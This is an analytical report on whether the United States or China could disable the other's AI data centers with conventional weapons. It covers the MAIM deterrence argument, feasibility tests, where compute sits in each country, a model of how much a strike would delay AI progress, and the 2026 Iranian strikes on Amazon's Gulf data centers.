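# Could the United States or China destroy the other's AI data centers with conventional weapons?

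## The proposal and the tests of feasibility

An AI data center houses the specialized chips on which developers train and run AI models. The United States and China both have many and keep building more, because the available computing capacity, or compute, limits how capable a model a developer can train and how many people can use it at once. These data centers are large, fixed buildings that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Some strategists have concluded from this that a state about to lose the race to very powerful AI could bomb its rival's data centers.

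The question is whether either country could destroy AI data centers in the other's homeland with conventional strikes, meaning attacks with non-nuclear explosive weapons. A conventional warhead has to hit the right building, whereas a nuclear warhead can miss by a wide margin and still wreck a data center. A single conventional hit may also put only part of the site out of action.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence means a system vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive work. A government that would strike to prevent AGI would have to act earlier than one that would strike only to prevent superintelligence.

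### Who has raised the idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, brought the idea of bombing data centers into public debate in 2023. He wanted a worldwide agreement to halt the training of the most powerful models, and he wrote that governments should be ready to enforce it with airstrikes on rogue data centers in any country that broke the halt.

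Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) included the idea in a theory of great-power rivalry. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They coined the term "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, for a standoff in which states deter each other's bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about the paper, thought that the two proposals were not very different at a high level of abstraction, but that Yudkowsky had left out building blocks such as an escalation ladder or a way to track chips.

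By the end of 2025, preemption was one of the standard policy positions under discussion. A December commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, described a debate that ranged from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military preemption modeled on nuclear deterrence. CNAS also published the text that set off the argument of September 2026, and the press widely reported that text as a call to bomb China.

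### The MAIM argument

MAIM borrows its shape from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a ruinous reply. The reasoning of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang goes roughly like this:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other state, or could lose control of the system and endanger them all. Rivals will therefore see a bid for it as a threat to their survival.
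2. Rivals will notice the bid before it succeeds. (The argument needs this premise even where nobody spells it out.)
3. Sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy.
4. Rivals will therefore sabotage the project sooner than wait for it to succeed, and a government that expects this will hold back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present this as both a description of where the AI powers already stand and a policy to build on. In their account, sabotage starts with espionage, because a state has to learn what its rival is building, and then moves to covert sabotage and cyberattack. Kinetic attack, meaning physical destruction, is a last resort if those fail. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney interprets kinetic attack as covering the energy infrastructure that frontier training needs as well as the compute itself.

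The argument's premises are open to doubt. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the argument as three claims leading to two conclusions and reviews the grounds for it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) casts doubt on the fear of domination by pointing out that a country that built AGI would still have to apply it, at a tolerable cost, to tasks that yield wealth or military power, and could sometimes fail. A rival who believed this would have less reason to risk a war. The premise about detection looks even weaker. AGI might arrive gradually, with no visible threshold, and then neither government would know when to carry out its threat or when to expect the other to act.

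The claim that sabotage is relatively easy matters most for the military question, but it covers very different acts. The ability to plant malicious code in a rival's network is poor evidence of the ability to deliver tons of explosives to buildings deep in its interior. If physical attacks are not feasible, MAIM depends on spies and hackers alone. A government confident in its network security and its staff would then have much less to fear, and might make a bid for AI dominance anyway.

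A state acting on MAIM also has to achieve more than one relying on nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction requires only a modest number of surviving warheads, because each can destroy a city. Under MAIM, the attacker has to stop a rival's project before it is finished and keep it stopped for as long as the rival is willing to rebuild.

### What Jacob Stokes recommended

Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report *Superpowers and AGI* (August 27, 2026), is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS and served as a national security official in the Obama administration. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without forecasting whether or when it will arrive, and follows the U.S.-China rivalry through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to achieving it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. He doubts that China is racing toward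 AGI the way Silicon Valley is. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not yet guide the Chinese AI community, and perhaps never will.

He ends with nine recommendations to American policymakers. One is for an exercise to explore in what circumstances and how Washington might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI effort. Others are for diplomatic channels with China and for preparations to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A government sure it could destroy the Chinese project would have less need to prepare for its success. Neither the summary nor the recommendations mention bombing. CNAS describes the report in its September 2 newsletter, *Sharper* (2026), as a study of the choices and risks that both sides face.

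TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents bombing as Stokes's own advice, but the passages it quotes do not support that headline. In them, Stokes lists what a country might do to "the leading state's AGI systems", which could apply to either the United States or China, whichever fell behind. He lists infiltration and cyberattack before missiles and bombs, and thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missiles and bombs "the final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, is more careful in using "consider", and the summary line below it is about preparing drills.

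Stokes asked the government to include strikes among the options it studies, but did not recommend carrying one out. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he said at an online event that the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should examine scenarios for disrupting a Chinese AGI effort. Studying such scenarios in earnest is an early stage of contingency planning.

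The quotations in circulation come from the written report and from remarks Stokes made at an event, a week apart, and some outlets blended the two. TechRadar and Azernews attribute the "final option" passage to the report. Azernews also quotes Stokes as saying that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions", and credits that line to Wilkins's outlet, Futurism. The remark that bombing "would cross a major threshold" seems to come from the report as well. The much-repeated phrase about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" was spoken at the event, which *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an angry editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, places on Thursday (September 3). The call to assess what intelligence would justify extreme measures also dates from that event, although Azernews puts it in the report.

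On the military question, Stokes claims little more than that conventional munitions can damage a data center, which is true of almost any building. This leaves open whether enough American munitions could reach Chinese data centers. A Chinese attack on American data centers needs the same scrutiny, because MAIM applies to whichever country is behind, and that country is China as long as American developers lead.

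### Five tests

Here, an attack is militarily feasible if the attacker's forces could stop enough of the rival's compute for long enough to change the outcome of the race. To do that, the attacker has to pass five tests in order.

1. Locate and count the sites. The attacker needs a list of targets, and the length of the list drives everything after it. A country that keeps its most important computing at a handful of sites presents a far easier problem than one that can spread the same work over dozens.
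2. Reach them. Both countries are roughly continental in size. A weapon, or the aircraft carrying it, needs the range to get from a base or a ship to the target, and the attacker needs to keep that base or ship in working order during a war.
3. Get through the defenses. Each country has some form of integrated air defense, a system that links radars, fighters, missiles and command posts so that each can use what the others detect. The useful measure is arrival probability: the chance that a weapon works, survives the defenses and hits its target.
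4. Do lasting damage. Burning roofs make striking photographs, but what counts is the outage, the time a site stays out of service, and it can be short even when the damage looks severe.
5. Repeat the attack. The defender will set about reconstitution, which means repairing the lost compute, replacing it or moving the work elsewhere. The attacker then has to strike again with whatever weapons and aircraft it has left.

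Moderate difficulties at each stage multiply the number of weapons an attacker needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 20 sites that matter, that each takes five hits to disable, and that half the weapons arrive. The attacker must launch 200 weapons. If operators restore service in three months and the attacker wants to keep the sites out of service for a year, it must attack four times, using 800 weapons in total, and the defender will be expecting every attack after the first. Halving either the share of weapons that arrive or the length of each outage would double the total.

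The defender can also improve these numbers in advance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two analysts at the research organization RAND, propose that the United States deter AI-fueled conflict by making its AI ecosystem more resilient. They draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Resilience shortens the outage and speeds reconstitution, so an attacker must do more to gain each month of delay.

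Finding a large data center is the easier part of the first test, since its size and power supply are hard to hide from satellites. It is much harder to know which of many similar buildings is training the model that matters, and the answer may change within weeks. One of Stokes's nine recommendations is that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI, which suggests that it does not have an adequate one now. The analysis that follows assumes that the attacker knows exactly which buildings to hit. This favors the attacker, probably by a good deal, so a strike that fails the tests would also fail in practice, but one that passes might still hit the wrong buildings.

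The five tests do not measure whether a strike would be wise or legal. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, responded to Stokes's proposal by warning that strikes on Chinese data centers risked a war between two nuclear-armed powers. His objection would hold even if every missile hit. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authority, and most lawyers reject a right to attack a threat that has not yet taken shape. Striking a data center that serves hospitals and banks as well as an AI developer would raise further problems under the laws of war. Feasibility is still relevant to whether a strike would be wise, because a government has little reason to accept such dangers for a strike that would not work.

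### The weapons and the two ways of using them

A cruise missile is a guided missile that flies under power within the atmosphere, usually low and at about the speed of an aircraft. Flying low keeps it below the horizon of many ground radars until it is close. But a long flight gives the defender many chances to find it, and a fighter that finds it can catch it. One-way attack drones work on a similar principle. They are slower and carry smaller warheads, but they cost so little that an attacker can afford to lose most of them.

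A ballistic missile burns its engine briefly and then follows a high arc to its target. It arrives in minutes, at several times the speed of sound, and only specialized interceptors have much chance of stopping it. But radar can detect it from far away, and its path is fairly predictable once the engine stops. A hypersonic weapon maneuvers within the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles also fly that fast, but a hypersonic weapon's maneuvers make it harder for the defender to predict where it will land. Hypersonic weapons are also expensive, which tends to keep stockpiles small.

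The guided bomb is the simplest of these weapons. It has no engine, so most of its weight can be explosive and it costs much less than a long-range missile. But it can only fall or glide to its target, so an aircraft has to carry it close.

Attackers can use these weapons in two ways. In a stand-off strike, they launch from outside the reach of most of the defender's air defenses, which reduces the risk to their crews. Each weapon must then carry its own engine and enough fuel for the whole distance, which raises its price and limits its range. In a penetrating strike, aircraft enter defended airspace and release their weapons near the target. If a bomber survives, it can deliver many cheap, heavy bombs and strike again the next night. The target must also lie within the bomber's combat radius, the farthest distance at which it can attack and still return, with or without refueling in the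 air.

Whether a missile allows a stand-off strike depends on how far inland the target is. A cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometers can hit a coastal city from outside defended airspace. To hit a data center 2,000 kilometers inland, the aircraft carrying that missile must fly deep into defended airspace before launching, so the attacker pays for the missile and still takes much of the risk of flying a bomber to the target.

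## Where the AI computing is and how many sites a strike would face

### China's eight hubs

China's national government plans where the country's large data centers should go. On February 17, 2022, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, and three other departments approved a system of eight national computing hubs, which are regions designated for large data centers, and plans for ten data center clusters, according to Wang (2022), in *Green Light for Mega Project to Ramp Up Computing Capacity*. The program is called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". The NDRC named Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou as hubs in December 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China plans four more data center mega clusters*. Two months later it added Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Hong Kong,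 and Chengdu-Chongqing.

China's stated reasons for building data centers inland are civilian. An NDRC official explained, in an account published by China's State Council, that most data centers stood in the east, where land and energy were running short, while the west had plenty of renewable power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) adds that lower average temperatures there make cooling cheaper. According to China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing*, planners first wanted the inland hubs for work that could tolerate delays, such as storage and backup. AI models can also be trained far from their users, and the inland hubs have since filled up with AI chips.

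China had 1,590 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the official figure in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. Guizhou had more than 150 EFLOPS of compute of all kinds in 2025, nearly triple its 2024 figure, and China Daily (2026) puts the AI share above 90 percent. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had more than 125 EFLOPS, 96 percent of it for AI, according to 廉 (2026). If these figures are comparable, Guizhou and Hohhot together hold about 16 percent of China's AI compute. Coastal Jiangsu, next to Shanghai, holds about 4 percent, based on the 65.5 EFLOPS reported in Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026).

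China does not seem to have published official figures for how much of its AI computing is near the coast and how much is inland. The three places above have only a fifth of the total. The rest includes Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, which are in the part of the country where most data centers stood when the program began. A large part of China's AI computing, possibly still the majority, is therefore probably near the coast.

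Compute that moves inland is harder to reach, but the same figures suggest that an attacker would have fewer buildings to hit. Coastal Jiangsu spreads its compute over 284 data centers, while inland Guizhou has 50, including those still under construction. The average data center in Guizhou has more than ten times as much AI compute as the average one in Jiangsu.

| Hub region | Approximate distance from the nearest sea |
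|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | 0–300 km |
| Yangtze River Delta | 0–350 km |
| Greater Bay Area | 0–250 km |
| Inner Mongolia (around Hohhot) | 450–600 km |
| Guizhou | 450–750 km |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | 900–1,100 km |
| Ningxia | 950–1,150 km |
| Gansu (eastern part) | 900–1,300 km |

The distances in the table are rough map measurements, and a missile would need more range than they suggest. Ships and aircraft would have to launch from some way off the coast. For Inner Mongolia and much of the north, the nearest sea is the Bohai, a nearly enclosed gulf behind China's own coastal defenses.

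Some compute is moving farther still. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan for the city's computing hub, encourages companies to build clusters of ten thousand or more chips in Xinjiang for Chongqing to use. Xinjiang is roughly 2,000 kilometers from the Pacific coast. The city wants to have 100 EFLOPS of AI compute available by 2027, from inside and outside its borders.

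Much of the computing power that Chinese companies use is outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad. It estimates their total computing power as equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The equivalent of about a million H100s is abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies use those chips over the internet. Bombing China would not destroy them, although Washington could cut off access to some of them by regulation.

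That leaves about 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China. The official total is in the same range if the statisticians counted 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at about one PFLOPS.

### The American campuses

American developers mostly build where they can get electricity soonest. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled data center finances and found that getting power quickly matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. In its example of a 100-megawatt American data center, a one-year delay costs more than $500 million over the center's life.

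The best public map comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images and permits. In late November 2026 it covered 99 sites worldwide with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment itself can draw. The United States has the most large sites. The five states with the highest counts lie in very different parts of the country:

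| State | Sites covered | Approximate distance from the nearest sea |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 15 | 0–1,000 km |
| Ohio | 7 | 550–850 km |
| Virginia | 7 | mostly under 300 km |
| Nebraska | 4 | 1,250–1,500 km |
| Iowa | 4 | 1,200–1,500 km |

The five largest campuses are in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Together they have 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent of the power that Epoch AI tracks. Their computing power equals that of about 4.9 million H100 chips. This is slightly more than the top of ChinaTalk's range for all the computing power that Chinese companies can use at home and abroad, though ChinaTalk's estimate is some months older.

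Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put an earlier set of 86 sites at 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026. If compute is spread roughly as power is, the five giants still have only about an eighth of the world total. More than half of the total is at sites that Epoch AI had not mapped, and many of those are presumably American. An attacker who destroyed every mapped campus in the United States would still leave a great deal of compute running.

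The list is also uncertain. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and stand within about 10 kilometers of each other, so a single entry may be several targets. Analysts disagree about sizes too. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI had Amazon's Indiana campus reaching one gigawatt first, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) placed the Indiana campus first and listed the Tennessee campus at 946 megawatts. Weeks later the Tennessee figure was 1,246 megawatts, and that campus ranked above Indiana's.

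Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Public data is therefore a weak basis for estimating the number of Chinese targets, though a government with spy satellites and informants certainly knows more.

### A model of strikes and delay

In 2026, an analyst published a quantitative model of how long attacks on compute could keep the United States or China from training an AI system of a given size. The analyst measures size in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. For example, a new algorithm that gets the same performance from half the calculations doubles effective compute. The milestones are an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and then superintelligence.

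The model has three main inputs: the growth of the world's compute, from a forecast by Romeo Dean; each country's share and how it divides among sites, from Epoch AI's datasets; and the rate of software progress, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because the datasets have little on China, the modeler started from ChinaTalk's estimates, which put China's share at about 14 percent of the world total, and lowered it to 9 percent by the date of the strike, reasoning that Washington will by then have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access. Nine percent seems reasonable for a study of bombing, since it is also roughly ChinaTalk's estimate excluding chips located outside China.

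The model then removes some of the defender's compute and calculates how much later the defender would reach each milestone than it would have without an attack.

| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50–90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain only | The leading chip factories and packaging plants | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
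| Medium | Both | A similar peak, but the attack stays effective until later in the race |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | Much the longest delay |

Chip factories make attractive targets because there are so few. The modeler counts fewer than a dozen plants that make or package the most advanced chips, and thinks losing them would cut off more than 90 percent of future compute for years. But the most important ones for the United States are TSMC's plants in Taiwan, so hitting them would not be an attack on the American homeland. China would also lose the TSMC chips it smuggles in.

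A strike on chip factories would be most effective years before superintelligence, when the defender has installed little of the compute it will need, but that is also when there is the least evidence that the danger is real. By the time a government is frightened enough to attack, most of the chips may already be in data centers.

An attacker would need to destroy several dozen data centers and factories, an estimate the modeler calls conservative. The modeler considers an American attack enormously difficult and a Chinese one almost infeasible, because China would have to destroy more sites with forces less able to fight far from home. The modeler expects an attack to cause a delay of one to five years, but no modeled attack in the last year before superintelligence gained more than three.

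A Chinese official report counts 42 clusters of ten thousand or more AI chips at the end of 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026). As a rough check on the number of targets, this fits "several dozen", but the true number could be far higher. At the minimum size, 42 clusters would hold 420,000 chips, while ChinaTalk counts more than four million in China, though many are weak. Either the typical cluster is much larger than the minimum, or most of China's AI chips are in smaller installations that the report leaves out.

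### Why new construction washes out a single strike

Destroying 90 percent of a country's AI compute would hardly delay it, because compute is growing so fast. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the world's AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, or doubling about every seven months. At that rate, most of the compute a country will have in a year has not been built yet, so a strike today could not destroy it.

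A simplified version of the arithmetic shows this. Let *C* be the defender's compute on the day of the strike, *g* the factor by which it normally grows in a year, and *f* the share that the attacker destroys. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, then after *t* years the defender has

*C* × (*g*^*t* − *f*)

instead of *C* × *g*^*t*. The loss stays the same size while the total keeps growing. With *g* = 3.3 and *f* = 0.9, the defender is back to its old level in between six and seven months. After a year it has 2.4 times its old compute instead of 3.3 times, which puts it about three months behind schedule. After two years, it is less than a month behind.

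The defender can therefore recover with very little repair, by putting the next shipments of chips into new buildings. Developers have recently built large sites on empty land and opened them in under two years. To prevent this recovery, the attacker has to keep destroying new sites as they open, which is why only the maximal attack does lasting harm in the model.

### Pooling what survives

A government under attack could also take the country's remaining compute away from other users and give it to the leading AI project. Companies normally spread their compute over many projects and use much of it to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. In the model, the leading project receives 90 percent of the compute that survives and of any built later, and uses all of it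 for research.

Suppose the leading developer has 20 percent of a country's compute, a figure invented for this example. At the model's starting point, it uses 37 percent of that to serve customers, which leaves 12.6 percent of the national total for research. An attacker then destroys 80 percent of all compute, evenly across the country. If the developer can use nine-tenths of what survives for research, it has 18 percent of the original national total, which is more research compute than it had before the attack.

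The full model gives similar results. Pooling chips in the leading project nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. After an attack on the supply chain alone, that project can end up further along than it would have been in peacetime, because the attack frightened the government into giving it everyone else's chips.

Pooling would be harder in practice. Google runs its own chips, Amazon deploys its own Trainium chips, and most others use Nvidia's, so engineers would have to adapt software before one project could use them all. Chips in distant buildings also work together less well than chips in the same building. But the government would have only a few owners to deal with. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Pooling would probably recover a good part of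 the loss, but it would take months, whereas in the model it happens in the same month as the strike.

### Whether the assumptions hold

All of this depends on the defender continuing to build. The modeler acknowledges that private investors might not want to pay for data centers under air attack, and the results assume that the government makes up the difference. Epoch AI (2025) put the typical cost of an AI data center at $29 billion per gigawatt. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that losing one year of operation would cost the owner roughly a sixth of that investment, before counting any damage. The largest American builders were also on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to spend more on construction and equipment than their operations bring in, so they increasingly need outside money, which lenders can refuse to provide.

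If construction stops, the model's main result no longer holds. A country that installs no new chips for a year falls about a year behind, even if it loses none of its old ones. In the example above, the defender lost 90 percent of its compute but was only three months behind a year later. If fear after a strike halts construction, it could set the defender back more than the damage does.

The American government could probably afford to step in. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking came to 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, and countries at war routinely spend far more than that on things they consider vital. Money would not solve everything, though. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper lists the limits on growth in peacetime, including chip factories, lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), electricity and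 electricians. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, map how such limits interact and point out that some take longer to ease than others. Skilled workers, for example, take time and a lot of money to train. They also show that a rival could attack power, water or the workforce as well as chips, while the strike model covers only compute and the factories that supply it.

Chips limit China's AI computing more than electricity does. Thirty gigawatts of data centers would use only about 2.5 percent of China's average grid load, compared with 5 percent of America's. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to remain far behind Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China makes in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion and predicts that China's shortage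 will get worse. The shortage would also slow China in replacing chips lost to a strike.

Guizhou province nearly tripled its compute in 2025, but its target for 2026 is 190 EFLOPS, a rise of about 27 percent. A country growing that slowly would need more than two and a half years to recover from a 90 percent loss. Guizhou is only one province, and local targets can be deliberately modest, but a model that ties China's growth to the world's probably understates how long a successful strike would set China back. American export policy would also affect how quickly China recovered. CFR estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

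The model's results depend heavily on its assumption about software, which is the hardest to check. The modeler expects hardware to add at most about a thousandfold to effective compute by 2030 and better algorithms to supply the rest. On the AI Futures Project's curve, AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them, so progress speeds up even after some of the chips are destroyed. This is why, in the model, nobody can hold off superintelligence indefinitely. If progress is slower than the curve, a single strike achieves even less, because the defender has more time to catch up before reaching the milestone. A long campaign against new data centers would achieve more than it does in the model, because the defender would depend more on the chips that the attacker keeps destroying.

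### Giant campuses or dispersal

AI computing in the United States is becoming more concentrated, but too slowly to shorten the target list much. In November 2025, the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. A year later, the five largest held about an eighth, though the two estimates are not strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The world's total has been doubling at the same pace, so the largest campus's share has stayed about the same. Destroying the five largest sites would do great damage but leave 72 percent of the mapped power intact.

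Chinese sites are smaller. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the Tennessee campus, by Epoch AI's estimate. The hub program is concentrating compute in fewer and larger sites inland, but few of them can become very large while chips are scarce. CFR expects that China could build some of the largest AI data centers in the world if the United States allowed large exports of H200 chips. China would then have more compute, and a larger share of it might be in a few places.

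## What the 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers showed about damage and recovery

The strike model starts from a given share of compute destroyed. Only real attacks can show how much damage a hit does and how long repairs take, and there were hardly any before 2026. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers run by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli attack on Iran. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes this as probably the first deliberate air attack on data centers in a war.

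### From the first fire to the September notices

AWS divides each cloud region into at least three availability zones, which have their own data centers and can take over each other's work. Chan explains in *Iran's revenge* (2026) that a region's zones are within 100 kilometers of each other but far enough apart that an ordinary accident should not disable two at once.

At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, objects struck a data center in one of AWS's three UAE zones and set it on fire. Firefighters cut power to the building and its generators, according to the AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. By the next morning, AWS had reported a power failure in a second UAE zone (MEED, *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities*, 2026). Late on March 2, AWS announced that drones had directly struck two of its UAE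 facilities and that a nearby strike had damaged a facility in Bahrain (w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, 2026). The strikes damaged the structures and interrupted the power supply, and in some cases water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

The third UAE zone kept running, although some of its services had problems because they relied on the other two. Across both countries, at least 25 AWS services were down and 34 more worked poorly. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps in the region had outages.

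Accounts of the Bahrain damage differ. AWS described a drone strike "in close proximity" to its facility, while Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage to debris from a downed drone. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran targeted the site deliberately. AWS was best placed to know, and its description suggests a near miss, but it doesn't specify whether the drone was intact when it came down. All three accounts could be true if air defenses brought down a drone just short of the building it was aimed at.

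Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain cloud region again in late March, but Amazon did not say whether anything had hit a building, according to Reuters reporting summarized in BTW Media's *AWS Bahrain disruption after drone activity*. Around the start of April, a strike reportedly damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. The country's Interior Ministry confirmed only a fire at an unnamed company, as Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports. The whole Bahrain region went offline that month after it lost a second zone. An attack also damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai.

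On September 15, AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone where the first fire broke out, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, according to its notice as copied in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. One of them had kept running in early March.

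| Amazon site | What happened | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, zone of the first fire | Objects struck it on March 1 | Data stored only there lost |
| UAE, second zone | Lost power by March 2 | Recovery work continuing |
| UAE, third zone | Kept running in early March | Affected; recovery work continuing |
| Bahrain region | Near miss by March 2, further disruption in March, second zone lost in April | Offline; data stored only there lost |

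In late October, almost eight months after the first fire, Amazon had still not restored service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

### Outage and destruction

A site can have an outage without losing any equipment, as when firefighters cut the power. Destruction means the owner has to buy and install new equipment. The Gulf strikes caused both, and Amazon's customers recovered much faster than its buildings did.

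On March 2, the software company Kong was already moving its Gulf services into the two undamaged Bahrain zones and expected to finish within hours, according to its log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). But the whole Bahrain region was offline in April. Other customers had more trouble leaving. In a March 4 notice copied in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026), AWS admitted that the attack had impaired some of its own tools for moving work elsewhere. In May, the database company MongoDB was still urging customers to leave the UAE, and it warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that data held only in Bahrain could not be recovered for the time being. AWS said that by September most customers were operating from other regions.

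Amazon's estimates of how long recovery would take grew longer. On March 3, it expected to need at least a day to restore power in Bahrain, according to the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). A month later, Kantrowitz (2026) reported on an internal memo that described zones in Bahrain and the UAE as "hard down" for an extended period. On April 30, AWS said that restoring the UAE region would take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. In September, it said only that it would give another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

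The first forecast might have held if Iran had not attacked Bahrain again. But if a building's owner can be so wrong about how long repairs will take, an attacker studying satellite images will struggle to tell whether it has to strike again. In July, Iran claimed its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). If the claim is true, Iran fired those missiles at a cloud region that had been offline since April. It may have wanted to prevent repairs, or it may not have known the region was offline.

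The UAE outage is the most encouraging part of this record for an attacker. Half a year after the March strikes, AWS had not fully restored any of its three UAE zones, even though the later hits reported on Amazon's sites were in Bahrain. That is twice as long as the outage in the first section's hypothetical example, so an attacker there would need only half as many attacks to keep a site down for the same period.

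The damage was probably less severe than the length of the outage suggests. Amazon told its staff to give both regions lower priority, most customers there had moved away, and any new equipment would have been exposed to further drone strikes. A government that believed it was in a race for superintelligence would repair its data centers far more urgently. Data could also have been lost without most of the machines burning, because a cloud service can spread one customer's files over many machines, and losing some of them may make the files unreadable even if the rest still work. But AWS said it was replacing infrastructure in the UAE, so at least part of the damage was beyond repair.

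### Soft targets, resilient services

Many analysts concluded that data centers are soft targets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects physical attacks on them to become more common as AI becomes more important. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, head of the power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. Most estimates put the cost of Iran's long-range attack drones higher, at $20,000 to $50,000 each, but that is still a tiny fraction of the facility's cost.

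Chan reported in the first days that the disruption was localized and limited, unlike earlier AWS software failures that had spread worldwide. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, said Amazon sets up its services so that losing one data center has little effect, but losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity for the work. In Bahrain the damage spread over several zones, which AWS said was more than its backup arrangements were designed to withstand.

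The data centers were soft targets, and their services mostly recovered after the strikes. Customers recovered by using computers elsewhere, which did not replace the ones Amazon had lost. That is a full recovery for a bank, but the strikes still reduced the number of working chips, which is what counts in an AI race.

It also helped that the two regions were a small part of AWS, so the rest of AWS could take in the displaced work. The company waived its March charges there at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to an Ars Technica report reposted on macaw.me. Twelve such months would be about 1 percent of AWS's annual revenue, which Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, puts at a rate of $169 billion. If an attacker destroyed half of a country's AI compute, the remaining half could not take in all the displaced work.

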